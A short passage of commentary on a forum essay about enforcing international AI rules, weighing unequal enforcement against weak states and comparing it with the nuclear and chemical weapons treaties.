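Any institution with the power to enforce its rules would face the accusation that it enforced them only against weak states. The forum essay, whose author comes from a country that has suffered from American intervention, still considers this acceptable if it prevents a catastrophe. It adds that the greatest dangers may not arise in poor countries.

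The second point weakens the first, because if the most dangerous programmes are in rich and powerful countries, enforcing the rules only against poor ones would leave most of the risk in place. It could also increase the risk by persuading vulnerable governments that they need their own weapon to deter intervention. The reply is stronger where weak states benefit from unequal rules, as many did when the nuclear treaty stopped their neighbours from building bombs.

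Equal rules would be fairer, and great powers accepted them for chemical weapons, which their armies no longer valued much. But the United States and China see AI as a source of economic and military power, so equal rules on AI would require them to give up something they badly want.
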